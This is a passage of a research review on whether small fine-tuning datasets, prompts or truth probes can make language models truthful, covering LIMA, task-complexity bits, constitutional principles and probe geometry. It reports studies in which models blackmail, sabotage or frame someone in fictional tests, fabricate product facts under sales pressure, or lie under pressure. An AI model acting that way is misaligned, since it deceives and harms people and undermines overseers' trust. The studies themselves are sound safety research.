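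Zhao and colleagues nevertheless disagree with Gudibande and colleagues about factual accuracy, arguing that good fine-tuning data can improve it. On four multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, the base model averaged 53.1%, the LIMA-trained model 55.9%, and a model trained on the long Alpaca answers rewritten by GPT-3.5 56.4%. All three began with the same knowledge, so Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to better use of it. That is plausible, but three points on an average of four tests is a small gain, and a model can do well on multiple-choice TruthfulQA without knowing the facts.

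The models in these experiments, LLaMA, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, are several generations old, and so is the version of GPT-4 that judged them. Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers were increasingly including instruction data in pretraining, which makes it harder to say what a thousand later examples add. We can infer little about current assistants from the win rates, but an answer can still sound right without being right.

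### Skill keeps improving after style stops

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA's supporters had mostly measured chat, where style counts for a lot. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples for tasks with answers that a program or a fixed key could check, including maths, coding and questions that take two steps to answer. Scores followed a power law:

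P = aD^(1/b)

P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on grade-school maths problems, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. The formula gives about 36% for 100 examples, 48% for 1,000 and 62% for 7,500, the whole training set. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/7.66), raising it by a little over 9%. On coding, b was 23.43, so the score also keeps improving, but by only 3% per doubling.

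To separate style from skill, the team had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors fell little further after the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew.

Two copies of Llama-3-8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 maths problems, were compared on the same maths test.

| Training data | Correct answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
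|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Maths problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

GPT-4o judged the answers using the same instructions as Zhou and colleagues. On maths problems, it almost always chose the model that was right a third as often, apparently because that model answered like a chatbot. It did so even though the problems had known answers and were easy to check. Training a model towards these preferences would have made it worse at maths. On the two-step questions, the judge did prefer the more accurate model.

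How far this counts against the hypothesis depends on how one reads it. The results of Raghavendra and colleagues contradict the claim they attribute to LIMA, that a small number of examples is enough for a model to reach its best performance on a task. Zhou and colleagues' wording in LIMA is more modest. As Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge, a rising maths score could also mean that the model is learning to apply reasoning it picked up in pretraining.

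Their experiment with new facts is harder to explain away. They wrote up 100 news items from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended, and fine-tuned models on them. One item said that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. To answer the test question, a model had to name the father of the artist with that year's most streamed song, so repeating the training example was not enough. A version of the model with earlier practice in such reasoning answered 55% of these questions correctly, up from 27% before it saw the news. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge that a model can use. But a hundred news items add at most a hundred facts, and they don't make the model more likely to say what it knows instead of repeating a popular myth.

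### How much truthfulness fits in the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of what a model learns in post-training is superficial, using TruthfulQA as one of their tests. Their method relies on the fact that a language model chooses each token in two stages. First, many layers of computation turn the text so far into a list of activations, h. Then a final output layer multiplies h by a grid of weights, W, to score every possible next token.

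Chen and colleagues kept the earlier layers of a base model fixed and added a correction, ΔW, to the weights W of the last layer. The model's next-token scores became (W + ΔW)h, where h is the output of the earlier layers. They adjusted ΔW to bring the model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the fully post-trained assistant. Since the correction cannot change how the earlier layers process a given text, they call whatever it captures superficial.

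On Llama-2, the correction reproduced all of the assistant's improvement in safety and toxicity, 58% of its improvement in maths and 78% of its improvement on TruthfulQA. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

| Model | Base | URIAL prompt | Fine-tuned on LIMA | New output layer | Full post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34 | 41 | 42 | 66 | 68 |
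| Llama-2-13B | 23 | 50 | 51 | 55 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 45 | 28 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen-3B | 40 | – | 44 | 65 | 74 |

The 78% combines 94% for the smaller Llama and 67% for the larger one. For Mistral and Qwen, the share was about 74%. Each score rests on only 100 questions, so chance could move it by up to ten points. Fine-tuned language models graded the answers.

Fine-tuning on LIMA's thousand examples did little for truthfulness in these tests. On both Llama models, it did almost exactly as well as a prompt with three examples, and it may have made Mistral less truthful. It produced a large gain only on Llama-2-13B, where the prompt produced the same gain. All four LIMA-trained models fell at least 20 points short of full post-training.

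The new output layer did much better on three of the four models. Chen and colleagues trained it on 717 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 100, so it had practiced on the same kind of question. It also had the assistant's probabilities for every token to copy, which contain more information than a written answer. It could also have learned patterns in the benchmark, such as opening a true answer with a negation. Its gains did not come from having more examples of truthful answers, and nobody tested whether they carried over to other kinds of questions.

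Calling the correction superficial is also problematic. An output layer computes each score as a weighted sum of activations, as a linear probe does. If the earlier layers already represent which answer is true, a change to the last layer could make the model say it. If they don't, the same change could still improve the model's results on these questions by favouring phrases like "There is no evidence that". The 78% is compatible with either explanation, but it does show that most of the gain on these questions required no new processing of the text. This is to be expected if post-training selects truthfulness, or something that resembles it, instead of teaching it.

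A new last layer can bring out the layout of a careful answer, which the base model already had available, but it cannot supply reliable addition. Given a problem about a bakery bill, the corrected model set out its working in steps, as the assistant did, and got each step right. It then added $204, $160 and $330 and wrote $894 instead of $694. Truthfulness probably involves both selecting answers and working them out. The model may be able to answer the mirror question correctly just by choosing differently among continuations it already has, but when it has to work out a claim, it needs to get the working right.

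On this evidence, a thousand good answers are enough to make a model sound like a helpful expert, but they do not reliably make it truthful. This doesn't show that a thousand examples can't teach truthfulness, because nobody designed LIMA's examples to distinguish it from other concepts that fit the same answers. Most of the answers are probably true, and nearly all are clear, detailed and confident, so they fit "write what a helpful expert would write" about as well as "write what is true". A fairer test would include questions to which the expert-sounding answer is false, and questions the model cannot answer, paired with an admission that it doesn't know. The unanswerable questions would have to differ between models, because they depend on what each model has already learned.

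## How much information must be added to a pretrained model?

The number of examples is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning adds to a model. A pretrained model could have predicted much of the text in a thousand good answers, and a prompt with three examples sometimes works about as well as fine-tuning on the thousand. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) compare methods such as fine-tuning and prompting by counting the bits each adds.

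### The shortest program that works

They describe a task by its inputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. In grade-school maths, the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches this score:

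C(T_δ) = min{len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ}

Here T is the task, P is a program and len(P) is its length in bits. A program that solves 90% of word problems from scratch has to parse English, plan a calculation and carry it out, so it is presumably very long. A program that does this using a language model may need only a few lines, because the model's weights, θ, don't count towards its length. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program. The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

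Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough to perform many complex tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for the best score that programs of each length can reach, without setting a cut-off for "short".

Examples, adapters and prompts can all be written as programs. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train and add to a model.

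| Method | What the program stores | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Compressed training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then answers |
| Adapter | The adapter's weights | Adds them to the model, then answers |
| Prompt | A compressed prompt | Puts it before each question, then answers |

The model itself compresses the text. A token to which it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Text to which the model gives a high probability therefore takes almost no bits. If the model gives "seven years of bad luck" a high probability after a question about a broken mirror, an answer that denies the superstition takes more bits. Adapter weights usually take 16 bits each. The length also includes the program's code, but not the standard software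 libraries it uses.

All the measurements are upper bounds. If a program of 5,000 bits reaches the target score, the complexity is at most 5,000 bits, but a shorter program may exist, and no general method can find the shortest one. The count also leaves out the work of finding the program. An adapter may have learned from all 395,000 maths problems in the training set, but the count includes only the bits needed to store its weights. A task that needs few bits may therefore still need many examples.

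### A few hundred bytes for mathematics

The team tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale.

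Most of those bits are probably code. The script takes up 3,704 bits of any program that uses a prompt with examples, as most of the best very short programs do. If the maths program is of this kind, its compressed prompt accounts for only about 650 bits, the size of 82 letters of uncompressed text. The models needed far larger programs, of slightly over ten million bits (1.25 megabytes), to reach their best scores at following checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase".

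Post-training greatly shortened the programs. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score and 25 million to reach its best score on instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the scores. The post-training data had included training examples for both tasks, so the post-trained model's weights already contained some of the information that the pretrained model had to get from a long program. Pretraining made good scores possible, since a copy of the model with random weights never scored above 1.1% in maths with any program, while the pretrained model reached 67.6%.

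Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these results to answer two critics of the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues had found that maths scores keep rising with more examples. The new definition allows for this because it includes a target score, and a higher target can require a longer program. A program of 151 kilobytes raised Olmo3 32B's score to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. The reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since nobody has said how short a program must be, or how high a score it must reach, for the hypothesis to hold.

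Chen and colleagues counted a change as superficial only if a new output layer could capture it, and concluded that much of the gain in maths was not superficial. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues retrained only the output layer of Olmo3 7B, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate compared with their other programs. A change that takes few bits to describe can therefore still affect how the earlier layers process a question, as a prompt does.

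### Truthfulness has no answer key

These measurements rely on a given scoring rule. That is reasonable for maths problems, which have an answer key. But a scoring rule for truthfulness would have to give 1 to true answers and 0 to false ones on every subject, so writing it down would already specify the concept.

A benchmark's answer key is a poor substitute, because a search for the shortest program that reaches a given score may well favour shortcuts. For example, "Choose the option that opens with a negation" is a very short program, and it would count as a solution at whatever score it reached on TruthfulQA. The team also found its best programs by running many and comparing their scores, which requires a scoring rule.

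The number of bits is probably not the main obstacle to specifying truthfulness. If truth is one of a thousand concepts that a model could follow, a ten-bit message is enough to select it (2^10 is 1,024), but the sender has to know which message selects truth.

### Asking for the truth

The obvious message is "Answer truthfully", which takes 136 bits even without compression. It contains no examples, so it relies on what the model has learned about the word "truthfully". In ordinary English, people who say what they believe are truthful even when they are mistaken, so the instruction may produce honest answers rather than correct ones. It also can't supply facts the model lacks.

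Ren and colleagues tried a similar instruction on their MASK benchmark, which pressures models to lie. They told two Llama-2 models to respond "in a way that is honest and truthful". The smaller model's honesty score rose by 12.2% and the larger model's by 8.8%, but both still lied in many cases. These are old models, and newer ones follow instructions better.

Rewording an instruction may not help much when a model has a competing goal. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested models acting as merchants who could sell more by inventing facts about their goods. The paper compared six versions of an honesty instruction, including a polite request, a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Under pressure to win, the models invented facts 43–93% of the time with these instructions and 82–99% of the time without them.

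Only a warning that described the penalty to the merchant's reputation reduced fabrication substantially. The rate fell to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 72% and 81% for two other models. The warning changed what the merchant stood to gain without explaining honesty any better, which suggests that misunderstanding the word "honest" was not the main problem.

Following written principles is partly a skill that models can learn through training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained five models, without human labels, to reason about whatever principles they received with a request. On principles absent from training, their responses won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons against models that had the principles only in a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), and 66.8–86.9% against models prompted to reason about the principles.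 These win rates do not measure whether the answers were true.

### Turning one sentence into many labels

A written principle can also replace human labels during training. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether the single principle of doing what is best for humanity could replace several specific rules. They wrote nine versions of it, such as asking which response someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

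Kundu and colleagues started with 44 questions written by people and had a language model generate 97,706 more, about matters such as power and self-preservation. Another model gave two responses to each. A third, with 175 billion parameters (weights), used one version of the principle to choose the better response. The researchers then trained a preference model, which scores responses, on these choices. The written principle therefore generated nearly a hundred thousand labels, although the labelling model was also given a few worked examples of its task.

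The team tested the preference model on nine sets of questions about traits such as a stated desire for power or survival. On some sets, it did nearly as well as a model trained with rules written for those traits. It did worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, the trait with the least obvious connection to the good of humanity. On those, it chose the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

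The general principle worked on these traits only when the preference model had 175 billion parameters, a large improvement over the next size down, 52 billion. Models of all sizes learned from the same labels, so differences in data don't explain why the smaller ones failed. They likely could not represent the concept well enough to learn it from the labels. This fits the idea that it is easier to use a dataset to pick out a concept a model already has than to teach it a new one.

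Kundu and colleagues see a "potentially huge problem" in leaving the AI to decide what is good for humanity, because its interpretation depends on its pretraining data and the culture behind them. A principle such as "choose the more truthful response" would have a similar problem. A labelling model that had learned the mirror superstition as fact would mark it as true and train other models to repeat it, so its labels would at best be honest, not necessarily true. The method can also reward evasive answers. Kundu and colleagues trained an assistant on the general principle without separately training it to be helpful, and it eventually became evasive.

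### Telling, showing and explaining

Developers can also put the description into the training data and hope that the model applies it. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, tested this with descriptions that conflict with the training examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 24 demonstrations in which the model answered questions about broken objects but refused to give medical advice about body parts. They added many rewordings of general statements about other body parts, such as "No question about toes should go unresolved by chatbots".

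The statements shifted the model's answers in the intended direction, but only slightly. They raised the log-odds of "Sure" over "Sorry" by 0.58 on average, which multiplies the odds by e^0.58, or about 1.8. A 1% chance of giving advice would become about 1.8%, although the paper gives 3%. In a second task, the effect grew surprisingly little as model size increased from 330 million to 175 billion parameters. A statement learned in training had far less effect than the demonstrations it contradicted, even though the same sentence might have worked well in a prompt.

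Words may have more effect when they explain an example than when they contradict it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that someone could prefer one response to another for several unrelated reasons, and the label doesn't show which one applies. An explanation can rule some of them out.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared demonstrations with and without such reasons. They used fictional situations in which Claude could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

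A set of 3 million tokens about a different kind of situation worked as well as that larger set, which had about 85 million. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The quality of this smaller set depended heavily on a step in which Claude rewrote each response using the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

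These results are good evidence that an example teaches more when it includes the reason behind it. The reasons were part of the examples, so the results do not show that a description can replace examples. The test also concerned misconduct rather than truthfulness. An equivalent example for truthfulness would deny the mirror superstition and explain that a belief's popularity is not evidence for it. The explanation might make the model less likely to learn only to start with "No".

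### When a description meets a contrary example

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, directly tested whether a description can resolve an ambiguity in the examples. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest option. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about one of these motives, then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

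The descriptions largely determined which motive each copy followed when the two later conflicted. The copy given descriptions of the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy given descriptions of profit chose profit 92% of the time. The team then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. This time the first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the first copy still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

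Rules that appeared only in the documents had a weaker effect than rules that the fine-tuning examples also demonstrated. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but two of its seven rules were not needed in any example. The model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had never read about the charter. The gain shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

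Most of these results come from a single training run for each condition. Pretraining had also taught the models nothing about the invented charter, whereas it teaches them a great deal about truthfulness, so a few contrary examples may do less damage to truthfulness. But if one answer in fifty in a curated dataset repeats a popular myth, those answers are evidence for following common opinion rather than the truth. A model could learn from them to repeat myths while still saying, when asked, that it should tell the truth.

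## Do models contain a direction that tracks truth?

If a model has already learned to separate true statements from false ones during pretraining, a few labelled statements might be enough to locate that separation in its activations. Many researchers think the separation lies along a direction in activation space, called a truth direction. They find candidate directions by fitting linear probes.

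### Fitting a probe

Each layer of a model computes a list of activations for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. To fit a probe, researchers feed in labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and record the activations at one layer, usually at the full stop, because the model has processed the whole sentence by then. Each statement becomes a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

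The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the average of the false points from the average of the true ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average for the true statements and μ⁻ is the average for the false ones. The entries of θ are the probe's weights, and the weighted sum is the statement's score. If the researchers first subtract the overall average from every point, a positive score means "true".

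The other common method is logistic regression. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this form:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(x − μ)))

Here x is the statement's list of activations, μ is the average of x over all training statements, and w is a list of weights. A fitting program adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The fitted w is the candidate truth direction.

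Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. As Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*, logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the training examples, so it tilts its direction away from any other feature that overlaps with truth. The difference of means doesn't make this adjustment, and in their tests it generalized slightly better to new kinds of statements.

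Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 if the statement names a city and its country, and −2 if it names a city and the wrong country, even if the statement contains "not".

| Statement | Label | Activations | Score with θ from the affirmative pair | Score with θ from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
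| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The two affirmative statements give θ = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). This probe classifies both of them correctly but misclassifies both negated statements. Its labels were correct, but they fit "the city and country go together" as well as "the statement is true", and the model represents the match between city and country more strongly. Logistic regression on the same pair would make the same mistake. With all four statements, θ is (2, 0), so the probe doesn't depend on the match.

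The result depends on the strength of the competing feature. If that strength were 1 instead of 2, the affirmative probe would score both negated statements at 0, and if it were below 1, the probe would classify them correctly.

### Searching without labels

Labels come from people, who may not know what is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to find truth in models using only its logical properties. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and the researchers reasoned that few other features of a model would follow this rule.

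Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions of each, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot succeed by detecting the answer word. It then fits a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, while keeping this quantity small:

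[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. It is also zero for a probe that always outputs 0.5, so the other term penalises uncertainty. The penalty is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS sometimes did well with only a single pair of statements. CCS does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice scored better, which takes one bit of information from the labels.

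Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. They found that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, and the result may not show that the model still represented correct answers it was no longer giving.

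Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the logic behind CCS does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it does not. Both terms of the CCS loss are then zero, so a probe that detects only whether a question has an even number of words can get a perfect score.

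The proof shows that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and the fitting program may never find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes then predicted whether a review was positive no better than chance, while many of them distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

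In another test, the prompt showed a character called Alice who answers correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, and the rest predicted the right ones. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

Alice's opinions are a bigger problem than the word "banana", because a curator can remove odd words from a dataset. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different groups believe, including superstitious ones. A superstitious person's opinions can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more logical rules would not necessarily separate the two. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many published probes, even ones fitted with labels, fail when a model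 plays a character such as a conspiracy theorist.

Labels did help with the simpler distractions. Farquhar and colleagues report that logistic regression trained on labelled data worked well in all their experiments. A few correct labels are enough to rule out "Banana", because the word has nothing to do with the answer.

### The trouble with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell did use labels in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), training a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that classifiers of this kind failed on statements containing "not", much as the affirmative probe fails in the toy example.

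Marks and Tegmark found a similar pattern in LLaMA-13B. The truth direction for statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one for their negations. The directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were nearly opposite.

They considered three explanations. The model might have no truth feature, only features such as whether a city and country match. It might have a separate truth feature for each type of statement. Or it might have one general truth feature, mixed with other features that agree with truth in some datasets and disagree with it in others, as in the toy example.

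Their transfer tests are evidence for a general feature. Probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were at least 92% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'". Truth, or something close to it, is the only obvious feature that would connect the two subjects. Training on statements together with their opposites also made the probes generalise better, as expected if the opposites cancel out a competing feature.

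Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler turned this picture into a two-dimensional account in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). In symbols, a statement's activations are roughly

x ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, while t_P separates them in affirmative sentences and reverses in negated ones. A probe that sees only affirmative statements cannot tell the two apart and learns their sum. In the toy example, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2).

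The remedy is to include negated statements in the training data and label each statement as affirmative or negated. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that fits one direction to the truth labels and another to these extra labels, then combines a statement's scores on both. The extra labels take almost no effort to add, since anyone can see whether a sentence contains "not", but the curator has to know that negation is the problem.

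### The direction changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer, whereas Poulis and colleagues fitted probes at every layer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,116 training statements for each task about simple facts. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they ranked negated statements correctly.

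The balance between the two directions explains the reversal. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%, close to the four-to-one ratio in the toy example. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. After that, t_G accounted for the larger share. Marks and Tegmark saw part of the same progression in LLaMA-13B, where the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite at layer 8 and at right angles by layer 10. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

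A small, uniform dataset can therefore mislead a researcher who uses it to choose a layer. A researcher with only affirmative statements would find a nearly perfect probe at layer 4 and have no reason to look further.

Directions for counting and arithmetic emerge later than those for simple facts. One counting statement reads "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, a probe trained on such lists had an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on them. The activations therefore carried some information about whether the count was right, along a direction that the easier examples did not reveal. (With two cities, a model can check each one without counting.)

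Probes transferred between subjects to some extent. At the same layer, a probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities, including negated ones. But probes did poorly on sums with three operations, even when trained on sums with two. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes' results with the models' own answers, so they could not rule out that the models were unable to do the harder sums.

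The truth direction also depended on wording. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about cities and "Answer:" after it, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. A direction found from a few hundred labels may therefore work well for one way of presenting a fact and badly for another.

More capable models seem to have more consistent truth directions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions.

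| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues argue that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the weaker models, not the probes. The choice among four kinds of probe made little difference for Llama-2-13B's chat version and stronger models. They also fitted probes to a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and these scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The direction therefore comes from training rather than from the flexibility of the probe.

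However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a direction that "carried over" may have done barely better than guessing. They also examined only one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced. The smaller model might have scored better at a deeper layer. The trend is still encouraging for small datasets, because if a model handles negation consistently, the curator has one fewer rival concept to rule out.

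### Truth, plausibility and common belief

Language models have to represent how likely a piece of text is, and true sentences are often more likely than false ones. Marks and Tegmark checked whether their probes had found only likelihood. They built a dataset called "likely" from 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each ending in either the token LLaMA-13B ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. If the truth direction tracked only likelihood, a probe trained on this dataset should also separate true statements from false ones.

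A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text beat guessing on some datasets but generally did poorly, especially where likely text tends to be false. For example, the model's top prediction after "China is not a country in" is "Asia". Probes trained on true and false statements did much better, so they detected something beyond plausibility.

This test can't separate truth from common belief. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial statements, so their data include no cases where what is true differs from what most people believe, a limit they acknowledge. Bao and colleagues think truth probes likely capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts.

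### Does the model use the direction?

A probe can pick up information that doesn't affect what the model writes. Researchers test for this by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations as it runs and checking whether its output changes.

Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-13B a list of Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked one. They then shifted the activations at the end of the unmarked statement along a truth direction and recorded how the model marked it. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means the model marked false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as false ones.

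| Source of the direction | Making false statements look true | Making true statements look false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| "Likely" text, difference of means | 0.61 | 0.60 |

A direction learned from statements about cities changed how the model judged Spanish vocabulary. In the strongest case, its average prediction on true statements went from TRUE with 77% probability to FALSE with 92%. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, or something near it, when judging a statement.

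But the plausibility direction also had a substantial effect, although the "likely" dataset has no truth labels. Its effect was larger than that of the truth direction from logistic regression on cities. A direction can therefore change a model's verdicts without being the one that tracks truth.

A model may also have more than one such direction. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for up to five mutually perpendicular directions that each turn "No" into "Yes" when added and "Yes" into "No" when removed. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, random mixtures of all five still switched every answer. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the share of answers switched fell from 100% with one direction to 27.1% with five.

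In this experiment, however, the correct answer is always "Yes" for true statements and "No" for false ones. A direction that makes the model answer "Yes" regardless of truth would pass the same test. This is the kind of perfect aliasing that Jayabahu described. Marks and Tegmark's result is less open to this objection because they fitted their directions to bare statements that required no answer.

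### Steering towards true and honest answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to change the answers a model writes. They worked with attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. For every head in LLaMA-7B, they fitted a probe to labelled answers from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. The best head separated true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. They then steered the 48 best heads at every token the model wrote:

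x′ = x + ασθ

Here x is the head's activations, θ is its truth direction, σ is how much activations normally vary along that direction, and α is the strength, which was 15 in the main experiment.

This took few labels. Li and colleagues used 81 of the 817 questions, 5% to find the directions and another 5% to choose the settings. They mention needing as few as 40 samples, but each question has about seven labelled answers, so 40 questions provide nearly 300 labels.

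They compared steering with other uses of the same 5% of questions. Each score below is the share of answers that were true multiplied by the share that were informative.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B unchanged | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% |
| Steering | 43.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% |
| Examples in the prompt and steering | 51.4% |

Steering used the labels more effectively than fine-tuning, but putting the examples in the prompt helped most. Steering had a larger effect on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. When the researchers could use half the questions to find directions, Alpaca's score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

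In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the score depended on the choice of direction. It rose from 30.5% to 31.2% with random directions, to 33.4% with directions from CCS, and to 42.3% with the difference of means.

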